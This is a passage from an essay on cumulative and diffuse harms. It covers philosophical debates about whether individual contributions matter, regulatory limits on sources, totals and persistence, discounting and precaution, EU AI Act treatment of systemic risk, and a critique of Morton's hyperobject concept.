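A regulator might prefer the second explanation because it does not require anyone to detect the effect of a single act. But Nefsky, in *Fairness, Participation and the Real Problem of Collective Harm*, points out that the explanation does not specify who belongs to the set. A torturer who makes no difference can ask why his act counts as part of what harms the victims. It might help to say that the torturers are taking part in a joint project, but many collective harms, such as drivers warming the climate, involve no joint project.

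McMahan adds a case that helps separate diffuse harms from cumulative ones. He assumes that people can just barely feel each shock. Suppose a thousand people each press a button that gives one shock to each of a thousand victims, and no victim is shocked twice. A million people then feel one mild annoyance each. Each press causes as much total pain as a Harmless Torturer's, but McMahan thinks it is much less wrong because nobody ends up in agony. In his view, the seriousness of an act depends partly on the severity of the suffering it adds to, whether the rest of that suffering comes from accomplices or from insect bites.

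If this is right, an assessor should report whether harms accumulate in the same people, as well as the total harm. A million annoyances and the Harmless Torturers' shocks are both diffuse, but only the shocks accumulate in this way. A company that adds to the burden on people already close to their limit cannot excuse itself by saying that others caused most of it.

### Triggers and buffers

Shelly Kagan took a different approach in *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011). He argued that most contributions do nothing, but a few of them trigger a large change, and nobody knows in advance which ones. Suppose a butcher orders 25 more chickens whenever customers have bought 25. A customer who doesn't know the current count has a 1 in 25 chance of triggering the order, so the expected effect of one purchase is

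(1/25) × 25 = 1 chicken

The size of the batch doesn't change the expected effect of buying a chicken. With batches of 1,000, a purchase has a 1 in 1,000 chance of triggering an order for 1,000 chickens, so the expected effect is still one chicken. If Kagan is right, an individual contribution seems negligible only because people usually see it have no effect.

One objection is that some harms may have no single act that triggers them. In Nefsky's version of Parfit's example, each of a thousand torturers turns a dial by one notch. The victim cannot feel the difference between any two neighbouring settings, but the first setting is painless and the last is excruciating. If no single notch makes the pain worse, no torturer has even a small chance of turning the decisive one.

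This may seem contradictory, since a thousand steps that change nothing should leave the victim where he started. Spiekermann (2014), in *Small Impacts and Imperceptible Effects*, argues that it is possible if the relation "feels the same as" does not carry over from step to step. Someone may be unable to tell a first shade of blue from a second, or the second from a third, and still see that the first and third differ. Similarly, the victim's pain need not increase every time the voltage does. Other philosophers deny that experience works this way, and the dispute is unsettled.

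The problem of contributions that seem to make no difference probably matters less in practice than in theory. Even Nefsky accepts in *Consumer Choice and Collective Impact* (2018) that most food choices involve sharp thresholds, even if nobody knows where they are. Many contributions that look negligible are also measurable. According to Spiekermann, a flight from London to New York causes about a tonne of emissions, which does tens of dollars of damage. A short Sunday drive might do no noticeable harm by itself, but it is part of a year of driving that does noticeable harm.

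A second objection is that, even if triggers exist, one purchase need not change expected production by about one unit. Nefsky points out that a farm that sells 1,000 fewer chickens than expected might advertise or look for new buyers instead of raising 1,000 fewer. Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, argues that the chance of reaching a trigger can also be far smaller than Kagan assumed. He imagines that Richard prints 20,000 paper T-shirts every month and always sells between 14,000 and 16,000. Richard would print 25,000 the next month if he ever sold more than 18,000. Kagan's reasoning suggests that buying one T-shirt should lead Richard to print about one more on average, but the unsold shirts act as a buffer, and sales almost never come near the trigger.

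By a rough calculation, the buffer makes the expected effect of one more purchase very small. Suppose Richard's monthly sales follow a bell curve around 15,000, with a standard deviation of 500. The chance that other customers buy exactly 18,000, so that one more purchase triggers the increase, is about one in 80 billion. Multiplying that chance by the 5,000 extra shirts gives an expected effect of about one 16-millionth of a shirt.

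The result is very sensitive to unusual months. Suppose there is also a one-in-1,000 chance each month that the shirts become fashionable, and that sales in a fashionable month are equally likely to fall anywhere between 15,000 and 25,000. The expected effect is then about 0.0005 of a shirt, which is still tiny but some 8,000 times larger than before. Years of ordinary sales figures would give little idea of how likely such a month is.

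In *Counting Your Chickens*, Isaacs, Lerner and Russell (2022) accept the T-shirt example but deny that the poultry industry resembles it. They cite an estimate that when people buy a very large number of extra chickens, farms raise about 0.76 more for each extra one bought. On that estimate, a million extra purchases scattered across the United States would lead to about 760,000 more chickens. The figure is below one because higher demand raises the price, and some customers then buy less.

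The expected effects of those million purchases, taken one after another, have to add up to 760,000, so they average 0.76 and cannot all be close to zero. If some are lower than average, others must be higher. A shop assistant who knows her store's ordering rules might know that her own purchase won't matter. But most customers have no reason to think that their purchase matters less than anyone else's, so Isaacs and colleagues conclude that these customers should expect an effect near the average.

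The disagreement is therefore largely about facts an assessor could check. Richard's buffer is so large that even 1,000 extra sales would change nothing, whereas poultry farms respond to changes of half a percent in national demand. To judge whether small contributions matter, an assessor should first find out how the system responds to large ones.

### What firms and states can be responsible for

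Most of this debate concerns a single shopper, and the excuse that one choice makes no difference is much weaker for a large firm. A developer that changes how an assistant with 100 million users behaves changes the exposure of all of them at once. A buffer that absorbs one purchase will seldom absorb a change that large. Even on Nefsky's dial, where one notch makes no difference, one person who turned it 300 notches would cause pain.

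Large firms also influence others. Nefsky doubts that ordinary shoppers persuade enough people for their example to matter, but accepts that a celebrity might. A leading AI developer is more like the celebrity, because competitors may copy its safeguards or its decision to do without them.

Small firms can still make the excuse. Spiekermann tentatively suggests that an act can be wrong because it could cause harm in combination with acts that other people might perform. This would require people to consider what others are likely to do. That is a lot to ask of a shopper but reasonable to ask of a company, which can study its market before releasing a product.

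The International Court of Justice considered a similar excuse from states in its July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change. Some participants argued that it is difficult or impossible to hold any one state responsible when many have contributed over a long period. The Court replied that scientists can determine each state's total contribution to emissions, past and present. It also held that an injured state can make a claim against one responsible state without pursuing all the others.

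According to the Court, the wrongful act is a state's failure to meet its obligations, not the emission itself. Those obligations include regulating private companies with due diligence, so a state can be responsible for a lack of regulation even if it did not emit the gases.

The Court separated this responsibility from the duty to compensate. A state can be responsible for breaking an obligation whether or not the breach caused damage. To receive compensation, the injured state must show "a sufficiently direct and certain causal nexus" between the breach and its own losses. The Court rejected some participants' argument that nobody could show this for a harm as diffuse as climate change, and others' argument that courts should presume it. Its advisory opinions are not binding, and it did not decide how much each state owes, leaving that to future cases.

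The European Court of Human Rights went further in one respect in April 2024, when an association of elderly Swiss women won a case against Switzerland over its climate policy. In earlier cases, the court had held states responsible only if they could have taken measures with "a real prospect of altering the outcome". Switzerland could argue that its emissions were too small for cuts alone to have changed the women's situation. The court rejected that argument. It presented its decision as consistent with the earlier cases, but *The Limits of Climate Change Litigation* describes this part of the judgment as new and controversial.

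Only part of this reasoning carries over to AI. A tonne of carbon dioxide has the same effect on the climate wherever it comes from, and states report their emissions. Lost skills and false beliefs have no comparable unit, so nobody could calculate one developer's share of them. But a regulator can require a company to monitor its users, disclose what it finds and maintain its safeguards without knowing the company's share of the damage. In the earlier solvent example, a regulator could fine the company for failing to test the water even if no patient could win in court.

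### Limits on sources, totals and persistence

The most familiar kind of rule limits each source. Suppose a chemical is harmless as long as its stock in the environment stays below 1,000 tonnes, and a regulator allows each factory to contribute 5 tonnes to that stock, or 0.5% of the safe total. Ten such factories would be no problem. A thousand of them would produce a stock of 5,000 tonnes, five times the safe total, although every factory obeyed the rule. (These numbers are invented.)

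The stock equation shows what else the regulator could limit. If N factories each release e tonnes a year, and the chemical has a mean lifetime of T years, the stock settles at

S = N × e × T

If 1,000 factories each release 0.1 tonnes a year of a chemical with a lifetime of 50 years, the stock is 5,000 tonnes. The regulator could reduce it to 1,000 tonnes by limiting each factory to 0.02 tonnes a year, limiting all the factories together to 20 tonnes a year, or allowing only a substitute with a lifetime of 10 years. The table shows what happens under each rule if the number of factories later doubles. The last column shows how much of a 1,000-tonne stock would remain if the chemical turned out to be more dangerous than expected and all releases stopped.

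| Rule | Final stock with 1,000 factories (tonnes) | Final stock with 2,000 factories (tonnes) | Left of 1,000 tonnes 20 years after all releases stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most 0.02 tonnes a year from each factory | 1,000 | 2,000 | 670 |
| At most 20 tonnes a year from all factories together | 1,000 | 1,000 | 670 |
| A lifetime of at most 10 years | 1,000 | 2,000 | 135 |

A limit on each source is the easiest to enforce, because a factory's owner only has to measure that factory's releases. But the regulator has to guess how many factories there will be, and tighten the limit whenever the number grows. Owners can also divide one factory into two and claim two allowances.

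A limit on the combined total from all sources holds even if the number of sources grows. Under the US Clean Water Act, for example, states calculate a "total maximum daily load" for a polluted river or lake, the most of a pollutant it can receive and still meet the quality standard. They then divide that amount among the sources. This requires much more of the regulator than the old US rule on cumulative impacts, which made agencies describe a combined effect but not limit it.

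The regulator must know how much pollution is safe in total, but an exact figure is seldom available for real ecosystems. It must also measure every important source, which is difficult when pollutants wash off thousands of fields rather than come out of a pipe. Finally, it must divide the total among polluters. Shares based on past releases reward the largest polluters, equal shares ignore that some factories produce more than others, and an auction favours whoever has the most money.

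Regulators can limit how long something persists without knowing precisely what total is safe, so such limits are useful when nobody yet knows how harmful it is. In 2022 the US Federal Communications Commission adopted a rule requiring satellites in low orbits to come down within five years of the end of their missions, replacing a 25-year guideline. In the simplified debris model, halving the time objects spend in orbit quadrupled the number that operators could add each year without runaway growth. But the number of sources can still grow under such a limit, and a less durable substitute may be more toxic.

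AI regulators mostly limit individual sources of risk, because every model has a developer they can identify. They can also limit the total across sources where they can count something relevant. In the example of 100 hospitals that all used one AI system, a health ministry could require that no more than 30 use the same one, so that a single fault could not close them all. Regulators would have to agree on how to measure people's reliance on chatbots, and how much is too much, before they could set a similar limit on it.

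Limits on persistence may be more practical for AI than they first appear. A city could sign contracts that end unless officials renew them, and require that its staff can still work without the software. A developer could offer a new model as a hosted service for a year before publishing its weights, because published weights cannot be recalled. These measures would keep more decisions reversible, though they would not remove habits people had already formed.

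### How much a late harm counts

A strict limit imposes costs now, while much of the harm it prevents may be centuries away. Economists usually compare the two by *discounting*, which reduces the value of a future loss by a fixed percentage for each year of delay. A loss L that occurs in t years has a present value of

L / (1 + r)ᵗ

where r is the discount rate. A loss of $1 billion in 200 years counts as about $2.7 million today if the rate is 3%, and as about $137 million if it is 1%. A policy that cost $50 million and prevented the loss would look like a waste of money at the first rate and a bargain at the second.

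One argument for discounting is that money can grow. If $2.7 million were invested today and earned 3% a year above inflation, it would be worth $1 billion in 200 years. Spending more than $2.7 million today to prevent a $1 billion loss in 200 years would therefore leave future people worse off than giving them the fund. Another argument is that future people will probably be richer, so losing a dollar will hurt them less.

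The fund may never exist, though, and nobody can guarantee that later generations would leave it untouched for 200 years. Money also might not compensate people for a poisoned river or a death. If a regulator applied a 3% annual discount rate to lives, one death today would count as much as about 369 deaths 200 years from now. The economist Frank Ramsey wrote in 1928 that discounting enjoyments merely because they come later is "ethically indefensible".

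Economists often separate these considerations with a formula that bears Ramsey's name:

r = δ + η × g

Here δ is the discount for lateness alone, g is the yearly growth in people's consumption, and η measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. The Stern Review, a 2006 report for the British government on the economics of climate change, set δ at 0.1% to allow only for the chance that humanity would not survive. With η at 1 and growth of 1.3%, its discount rate was 1.4%. The economist William Nordhaus favoured a rate of about 5.5%, closer to the returns that investors earn. The billion-dollar loss is worth $62 million at Stern's rate and about $22,000 at Nordhaus's, so the choice of rate can matter far more than scientific uncertainty about the harm.

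Not discounting the future at all also has strange results. If every future year counted as much as this one, a tiny benefit that lasted long enough would justify almost any sacrifice today.

Uncertainty about the right discount rate gives late harms more weight than the average rate would. If 1% and 3% are equally likely to be right, the average of the two present values is about $70 million. A single rate of about 1.3% would give the same value. That rate is below the 2% average because the loss almost disappears at 3% and so adds little to the average present value. Partly for this reason, some governments use rates that fall over time. The British Treasury's 2022 guidance used a rate that started at 3.5% and fell to 1% for effects more than 300 years away.

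The formula also shows why discounting is a poor guide to accumulative catastrophe. Discounting rests on the assumption that economic growth will make future people richer, but a society whose institutions were wearing out might get poorer. With Stern's values for δ and η, and consumption shrinking by 0.5% a year, the discount rate would be −0.4%. A loss of $1 billion in 200 years would then count as about $2.2 billion today. When calculating how bad a catastrophe would be, an assessor should therefore not use a growth rate based on the assumption that it won't happen.

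### Acting before the evidence is complete

A regulator can avoid some mistakes by waiting for better evidence, but it has to decide what to allow in the meantime. Suppose a new product would bring benefits worth $10 million a year but might also cause harm worth $30 million a year. In five years a study will show whether it is harmful, and if it is, the regulator will ban it. Until then, the regulator can either allow the product or keep it off the market.

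Allowing it now brings $50 million in benefits over the five years. If the product is harmful and the harm ends with the ban, the damage is $150 million. The regulator should then wait only if the chance that the product is harmful exceeds 50/150, or one in three. But if the harm would continue for another 45 years after the ban, the damage is $1.5 billion, and the regulator should wait if the chance exceeds 50/1,500, or about 3%. (Discounting at 3% would raise this to about 6%.)

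The evidence about the product is the same in both cases, but a smaller chance of harm justifies waiting in the second because the regulator could not undo a mistake. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher made a general version of this argument in 1974, showing that keeping a choice open has a value of its own if better information is expected.

The Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992, contains a weak version of the precautionary principle. It says that where there are threats of "serious or irreversible damage", a lack of full scientific certainty is not a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. Stronger versions would require producers to prove that their products are safe. *The Limits of Climate Change Litigation* argues that the European Court of Human Rights could not adopt a strong version without departing from its earlier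 environmental cases.

Precaution can also cause harm. If the product in the example is safe, waiting costs $50 million. If it is a medical system that would have saved ten lives a year, fifty people die, which is as irreversible as any damage from the product. After the 2011 accident at Fukushima, Japan shut down its nuclear reactors and electricity prices rose. The economists Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi estimated that people used less heating as a result, and that the cold killed more people than the accident itself.

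Waiting for evidence is also pointless if none will arrive. Some harms from AI appear only through use, so a regulator who banned a system until somebody had measured its effects over ten years would never find out what they were. A limited release is often better. If only 5% of the intended users had the system for the first five years, any harm would reach far fewer people, and researchers could compare those users with an unexposed group, which investigators of diffuse harms usually lack. But a small trial could not reveal effects that depend on widespread use, such as what happens to a profession when most of its members stop practising a skill.

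David Collingridge described this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, governments can change it easily but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, it is so established that changing it is slow and expensive. Limits on persistence help because they keep the cost of late changes low, and because a regulator can impose them without knowing exactly which harm to expect.

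### Spread and accumulation in EU AI law

The EU's AI Act deals with systemic risk mainly by regulating individual models. It defines this risk in terms of a model's "high-impact capabilities", which it presumes a model has if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The European Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk on other grounds, including its number of users. The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the market if it has at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU.

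The Act therefore accounts for how widely one model spreads, but much less for the combined effects of many models. Fifty models, each trained with a tenth of the threshold amount of computing, would together use five times the threshold without any of them crossing it. Computing power doesn't add up to risk the way tonnes of a chemical can, and fifty weak models may be much safer than one strong one. For a capability such as designing a weapon, it makes sense to concentrate on the strongest model. For overreliance or misinformation, the total number of people using such models may matter more.

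The Act's clearest wording on accumulation is in recital 29, a part of its preamble that explains the ban on certain manipulative AI systems. The significant harms it describes include "harms that may be accumulated over time", so a company could not escape the ban merely because each interaction did little damage. But recitals only guide the interpretation of a law and create no duties themselves. The ban is also limited to systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques, or exploit vulnerabilities such as age or disability. An honest and useful assistant whose users gradually lost a skill would probably fall outside the ban.

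The Commission published the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in July 2025 as a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the Act. Its safety chapter repeats the elements of the legal definition and adds six characteristics that help make a risk systemic. The risk may grow with a model's capabilities or with its reach, materialise quickly, set off other risks, be difficult or impossible to reverse, or allow a few people or events to do disproportionate damage.

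Several factors on the list suit cumulative risks, particularly reach, chain reactions and irreversibility. But the list counts speed as a reason to treat a risk as systemic and does not mention slow build-up. A developer could therefore argue that a cyberattack is more clearly systemic than a gradual loss of skill, even if the loss of skill would be harder to notice and repair.

The Code names four risks that developers must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Developers must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to public health and to society as a whole. This second requirement can cover a slow harm, but only if the developer identifies it. Developers may have little reason to search for harms that come from their products' popularity.

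The Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has had the power to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate models itself, and require developers to restrict or withdraw them. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For models that were on the market before August 2025, developers have until August 2027 to comply.

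The first two months of enforcement are too short to judge how the Commission will treat slow harms, but the Act's reporting requirement may miss some of them. Developers of models with systemic risk must report serious incidents, which the Act defines as incidents or malfunctions that lead to results such as death or serious harm to health. If an assistant made millions of people slightly lonelier, there might be no incident or malfunction to report. The Commission would then have to use its power to demand information, for example by asking a developer how often the same users have harmful conversations.

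Paz (2025), in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, faults the whole risk-based approach, which sorts AI systems into categories and regulates the riskier ones more strictly. In his view, such rules assume that causes have stable and proportionate effects and that companies will respond to regulation predictably. He argues that in practice companies adapt, and may divide a high-risk system into parts that each fall below a threshold or pass the risk on to customers. Harm then moves to places regulators don't monitor, while official records show improved compliance.

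Paz recommends that regulators treat each rule as an experiment. They would map the companies, users and incentives involved, simulate how the companies and users might respond, and revise the rule as evidence came in. Paz does not conclude that regulation is hopeless, unlike those who claim that AI is a hyperobject and therefore beyond regulation.

Paz's warning about adaptation is plausible, because any threshold gives companies a reason to stay just below it. But he argues mainly from the general properties of complex systems, not from measurements of how AI companies have responded to the rules. Like Kasirzadeh's, his simulations would lack measured feedbacks.

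The word "linear" also misidentifies part of the problem. The thousand factories went five times over the safe total by addition alone, without feedback or strategic behaviour. A regulator could correct that within a risk-based system by setting a shared limit, and could correct for adaptation by revising its thresholds. Paz maintains that no such refinement would be enough, which may be true of harms that amplify one another. For harms that only add up, the AI Act's more immediate weakness is that it makes no one responsible for calculating the total.

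## What a hyperobject is

The philosopher Timothy Morton introduced the word *hyperobject* in the final section of *The Ecological Thought* (2010). In a 2013 interview with The Brooklyn Rail, Morton recalled writing about a "mesh" that connects everything, and about the strange beings in it at every scale. At first these were living things, such as frogs, worms and viruses, but pollution, Styrofoam and the Great Pacific Garbage Patch seemed strange to Morton in the same way. People could not see or touch these things, yet they were real, had effects, and extended over enormous stretches of space and time.

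Morton developed the idea in essays and in posts on Arcade, a Stanford University website, and then in the book *Hyperobjects* (2013). The book's main example is global warming. In *Poisoned Ground* (2013), Morton also lists nuclear radiation, tectonic plates, the biosphere and evolution.

### Objects that nobody fully knows

The book relies on *object-oriented ontology*, a theory of what exists that the philosopher Graham Harman founded. According to this theory, things exist apart from their relations to people and to one another. Morton (2015) explains in *Zero Landscapes in the Time of Hyperobjects* that an "object" need not be solid or still, but it must be distinct from us and must not exist only because we can see it.

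The other idea is that no observer has access to the whole of a thing. Harman took it from Martin Heidegger's example of a hammer, which a carpenter hardly notices until it breaks. In Harman's reading, using the hammer brings out some of its qualities and studying it brings out others, but neither reveals everything about it. He says the same of encounters that involve no people, such as a raindrop landing on a mountain, where the raindrop comes into contact with very little of the mountain.

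Harman and Morton say that part of every object "withdraws", meaning that there is always more to a thing than anyone or anything else can register. They don't mean that the object does something. Morton's example is a video of a black hole, which would not be a black hole however good the camera was.

Both ideas apply to a teaspoon as much as to the climate. Morton argues that hyperobjects are special because they are so large and last so long that people can no longer overlook what is true of every object.

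### The five properties

Morton's list usually has five properties, but the one in *Zero Landscapes* has four. Edwards (2024) counts a sixth, the power of objects to make ethical demands on people, in *From Speculative Realism to an Aesthetics of Scale*, a doctoral thesis that examines the concept closely.

*Viscosity* means that hyperobjects stick to people, who are in contact with them before they find out and cannot get away afterwards. In Arcade's *Viscosity*, Morton explains that the more you know about a hyperobject, the more entangled with it you realise you already are. For example, when radioactive particles from the Fukushima accident reached California in 2011, residents who read about it learned that they had already been exposed. Contact varies in degree, though, which the metaphor of stickiness tends to obscure. Edwards points out that the nuclear material at a power station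 fifty kilometres from his home might affect which beach he visits, whereas a kilogram of plutonium in New Mexico would not.

*Nonlocality* means that no local event reveals the whole of a hyperobject. In Arcade's *Nonlocality*, Morton says that someone who feels raindrops is in some sense experiencing global warming, but that no list of catastrophic storms contains global warming itself. This is close to the definition of a diffuse risk. Morton takes the word from quantum physics, where measurements on widely separated particles can match in ways that no ordinary signal could explain. The climate extends over the planet in a much more ordinary way. In a sympathetic review, *Hyperobjects*, Welling (2015) doubts that quantum theory fits object-oriented ontology as well as Morton thinks. *Poisoned Ground* claims that rain is less real than the global warming it manifests. This does not follow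 from nonlocality, and it seems to conflict with Morton's view that no object is privileged over others.

*Temporal undulation* has a literal and a figurative meaning. Literally, massive objects bend space and time, so clocks run slightly faster on an aeroplane than on the ground. In a "more figurative sense", as Arcade's *Hyperobjects are Gaussian* puts it, hyperobjects last so long that we see them foreshortened, like the far end of a long street. Plutonium-239, one of Morton's examples, has a half-life of 24,100 years. Of one kilogram, about 972 grams would remain after a thousand years, 56 grams after 100,000 years, and 10 grams after 160,000 years. Only the figurative meaning applies to plutonium, because a kilogram of it barely bends space and time, and its half-life is unrelated to that effect.

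*Phasing* means that people see only part of a hyperobject at a time, so it seems to come and go. Morton explains this with *phase space*, a mathematical space with one dimension for each quantity needed to describe a system. A swinging pendulum needs two, its angle and its speed, and the climate needs an enormous number. One of Morton's examples is El Niño, a recurring warming of the tropical Pacific. A farmer in Peru may have floods one year and ordinary weather for the next few, while the ocean and atmosphere keep changing out of sight.

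Morton concludes from the climate's phase space that the climate is a higher-dimensional object we cannot see directly, but a phase space describes a system rather than the physical space it occupies. A pendulum, for example, has a two-dimensional phase space and still hangs in an ordinary room. Some of the coming and going is also real, since the warm water of an El Niño eventually disperses.

*Interobjectivity* means that we never experience anything directly, only through its effects on other things. For example, a dinosaur steps in mud, the mud turns to rock, and 65 million years later somebody finds the footprint. Morton adds that a living dinosaur would also have known itself only in part. Scientists who reconstruct past rainfall from tree rings work from such traces, as does anyone who reads a thermometer. Morton accepts that interobjectivity applies to every object.

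Each of the five combines a claim about a thing with a claim about what people can know of it.

| Property | About the thing | About human access |
|---|---|---|
| Viscosity | It is in people's bodies and surroundings, and they cannot easily remove it | People often discover the contact late |
| Nonlocality | Its parts and effects are in many places | Nobody can observe all of it from one place |
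| Temporal undulation | It lasts far longer than a human life | People find such periods hard to imagine |
| Phasing | It has many changing parts | People notice it at some times and not at others |
| Interobjectivity | It leaves marks on other things | People know it only through those marks |

The claims in the middle column are true or false whether or not anyone is observing. Those in the right column describe people, and better instruments could make some of them false without changing the thing itself, as a working level gauge would have done at Texas City. Anders's idea of effects too large to take in belongs entirely in the right column.

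Morton argues that seeing only flickering pieces of a hyperobject is a sign that it is real. But a partial view could come from one large thing or from several unrelated ones. If ten hospitals reported computer failures in the same month, investigators would need evidence of a common cause before treating the failures as pieces of a single object.

### Association, correlation and probability

Boulton's *Theoretical Background* quotes a passage from the book in which Morton considers a cancer that may have come from a hormone-disrupting chemical. Statistics suggest the connection but never point to a direct causal link. Morton concludes that with hyperobjects, association, correlation and probability are "the only things we have to go on, for now", and calls this Humean. David Hume, the eighteenth-century philosopher, argued that we see one kind of event regularly follow another but never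 see the causal connection itself.

Morton is often right about individual patients. In the earlier solvent example, nobody could tell which patients the solvent had made ill. But investigators can be much more certain about whether the solvent causes kidney disease in general. They can check whether heavier exposure leads to more disease, study what the solvent does to kidney cells, and sometimes run a randomised trial, as researchers did with chatbots and loneliness. This evidence is probabilistic, but it can leave little doubt.

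Morton adds that the lack of direct proof helps tobacco companies and people who deny global warming. They rely partly on confusing whether something caused a particular case with whether it causes such cases in general. It may be impossible to prove that cigarettes caused one smoker's cancer, but this is no reason to doubt that cigarettes cause cancer.

If Hume was right, his point also applies to a hammer and a nail, so it doesn't distinguish hyperobjects from anything else. In a review of the book for Public Seminar, the theorist McKenzie Wark accepts that association, correlation and probability are all we have for understanding hyperobjects, but regards this as ordinary modern science. She argues that it seems weird only by nineteenth-century standards.

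Seguin (2016), in *Nature is What Hurts*, finds it useful that Morton treats global warming as an object instead of a process. People who talk about a process tend to say that no particular flood is due to warming, whereas an object can act on other objects. Treating warming as an object may correct this habit of speech, but it doesn't replace estimating how much warming contributed to a particular event. If every raindrop is a manifestation of global warming, that includes the rain from a storm that warming made twice as likely and the rain from a storm whose likelihood it didn't change. Yet warming would account for half the risk of the first storm and none of the risk of the second.

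### Whether almost everything qualifies

According to Edwards, the book's examples of hyperobjects include a black hole, the Florida Everglades, all the nuclear material on Earth, plastic bags and capitalism. The book also counts a single Styrofoam cup, because it can outlast a person. Edwards argues that if a hyperobject only has to be larger or longer-lasting than a human, skyscrapers and hippopotamuses also qualify.

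Edwards also finds a conflict between the definition and the philosophy behind it. Object-oriented ontology gives humans no special status, yet hyperobjects are defined relative to humans. Morton says in the book that they are also "hyper" relative to worms, lemons and ultraviolet rays. Edwards objects that if any comparison counts, the tea on his desk is a hyperobject because it is bigger than his pen, and the pen is one because it will outlast the tea.

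A defender of Morton could point out that hyperobjects are by definition *massively* distributed in time *and* space, which rules out the hippopotamus, the pen and the single Styrofoam cup. The cup lasts a long time but lies in one place, like the unexploded wartime bomb. Morton would have to give up the cup as an example and keep only the world's Styrofoam as a whole.

*Hyperobjects and Creativity* (Morton, 2018) defines a hyperobject as something so vastly distributed "relative to the observer" that we might not think it is an object at all. This makes "hyperobject" a relative word like "large" or "remote", and whether it applies could depend on who is observing. Such words have no sharp boundary, but people use them without trouble.

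The reply keeps the term defensible but makes it less useful. The term covers both plutonium, which decays at a known rate, and capitalism, which does not. It also covers the biosphere, which keeps people alive, and Styrofoam waste. Calling something a hyperobject means that it is very large and long-lasting relative to somebody, and almost everything else about it remains to be found out.

### The work behind the knowledge

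Wark's main objection is that Morton hides the labour that makes hyperobjects known. She uses an example that Morton borrows from the philosopher Edmund Husserl. Someone holding a coin can see only one side at a time, and turning it over to see the other side hides the first. Morton is interested in the side that is always out of sight, but Wark thinks philosophers should pay attention to the work of turning the coin.

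Scientists know the climate through satellites, weather stations, computer models, and long negotiations over common standards. According to Wark, scientists first produce knowledge this way, then a writer generalises their results into a metaphor such as the hyperobject, and finally the writer presents the metaphor as something deeper than the science it came from. Morton writes that modern people received information about hyperobjects "from aliens", and Wark replies that it came from the natural sciences. She argues that people need climate science to understand hyperobjects but can do climate science without the concept.

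Morton's best defence is to separate a thing's existence from our knowledge of it. *Poisoned Ground* says that global warming "is not a function of our measuring devices", and in one sense this is plainly true. CFCs, for example, were destroying ozone before anyone detected the loss. Wark objects that Morton's sentence leaves out the order in which people came to know about warming, but a thing can exist before anyone has done the work of finding it.

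The claim that Morton erases the science is also too strong. The same article describes hyperobjects as things that people can think and compute but not touch, and says contemporary science makes all of them discoverable. Even so, Wark identifies a gap in the concept. A good climate model and a bad one both fail to capture the whole climate, so the idea of withdrawal doesn't help anyone choose between them. Scientists choose by comparing the models' results with measurements, which takes the kind of work Wark describes.

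### Why anyone should act

Will Davies, in *The uncanniness of climate*, observes that Morton clearly cares about humans and other things but doesn't fully explain why. As Davies reads the book, people have no choice but to care, because they have nowhere else to go, and they must act because they cannot know, rather than wait in the hope of knowing. Morton doesn't appeal to people's need for a healthy environment or to economics, having rejected both putting humans at the centre and treating the non-human world as a resource. Davies also finds the role of science ambiguous, because Morton thinks a style of science that promises objectivity and clear causes encourages denial, yet relies on science for the fact that the planet is warming.

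The idea that people have nowhere else to go supports a reasonable argument. Morton often says that there is no "away" to throw things to. A factory owner who pipes waste into a river may feel that it has gone, but it has only reached somebody else. The argument gives anyone who already thinks it wrong to poison a neighbour a reason to care about people downstream and people not yet born, but it does not show why poisoning a neighbour is wrong.

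Acting without full knowledge is harder to turn into advice. According to a review in Society and Space, Morton wants precaution to be the "guiding principle". But precaution can be a reason to reject either option in a decision. Japan's closure of its reactors after Fukushima, for example, avoided one danger and created another. Seguin accuses Morton of a kind of quietism, citing a passage in which Morton considers hybrid cars, solar panels, nuclear power and revolution and finds every position "wrong".

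Morton still sees a point in acting. In the passage Seguin quotes, Morton says that driving a hybrid car is worthwhile (Morton drives one) even though it won't solve the problem. Welling mentions another proposal Morton discusses, to encase plutonium in gold. The gold would absorb gamma rays, and people might look after the plutonium instead of trying to forget it.

Welling raises a further problem that these replies do not address. Morton treats distance as an illusion that protects people from the nearness of things. Fallout and warming reach everyone but do not harm everyone equally, and Welling says that the victims of the atomic bombs in Japan deserve more attention than the book gives them. Nixon's account of slow violence includes such differences, while an ethics that starts from the idea that everyone is inside the same object has to add them afterwards.

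### The end of the world

The subtitle of Morton's book is *Philosophy and Ecology after the End of the World*. Morton uses "world" for something that depends on a difference between foreground and background, or between here and there, so its end is not an apocalypse. People used to be able to treat the weather as a background to their lives, but Morton thinks they no longer can once they know that it is part of global warming. The book therefore tries to explain what experience is when there is no longer anything like a world.

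Edwards argues that this task rests on a claim Morton never properly defends, that at some scale of encounter the concepts of experience and world stop working. He finds that Morton uses "world" to mean several things, including a background, the horizon of a person's experience, and all objects together. An argument that one of these has ended doesn't show that the others have. Morton also describes hyperobjects as uncanny, a word that for Heidegger partly concerns a person's anxious place in the world. Edwards doubts that Morton can keep that idea without a working concept of world.

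Everyday examples partly support Edwards. Welling points out that quantum physicists presumably use pencils like everyone else, and that animals could not survive without perceiving distance. A climate scientist also experiences graphs, thermometers and colleagues in the ordinary way, and her knowledge of the climate depends on perception at every step, even though it goes far beyond what she can perceive.

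The claim is easier to defend if it is about attention. On this reading, experience continues as before, but people now worry about some things they used to ignore, such as a warm day in February. This does happen, but it may often not last. The Twitter users who stopped remarking on unusual temperatures seem to have gone back to treating the weather as background.

Morton may no longer want to defend the stronger claim. Edwards reports that in May 2024 Morton told him, "I'd never write Hyperobjects now", and suggested reading the book as a sort of Buddhist theosophy. Edwards still examines it as a theory because it has been influential and Morton has not disavowed it. Reading the book as Morton suggests avoids many of the objections about definitions and consistency, but its arguments then no longer give readers a reason to believe that global warming, plutonium and capitalism are the same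 kind of thing.

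## Whether the hyperobject concept improves a risk assessment

A concept can be useful even if the philosophy behind it is weak. In 1824 the French engineer Sadi Carnot correctly argued that the temperatures between which a heat engine works limit its efficiency, although he thought heat was a fluid. The concept of a hyperobject might similarly help risk assessors evaluate a persistent chemical or an AI assistant, despite the objections to Morton's definition.

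### Three tests for a new risk concept

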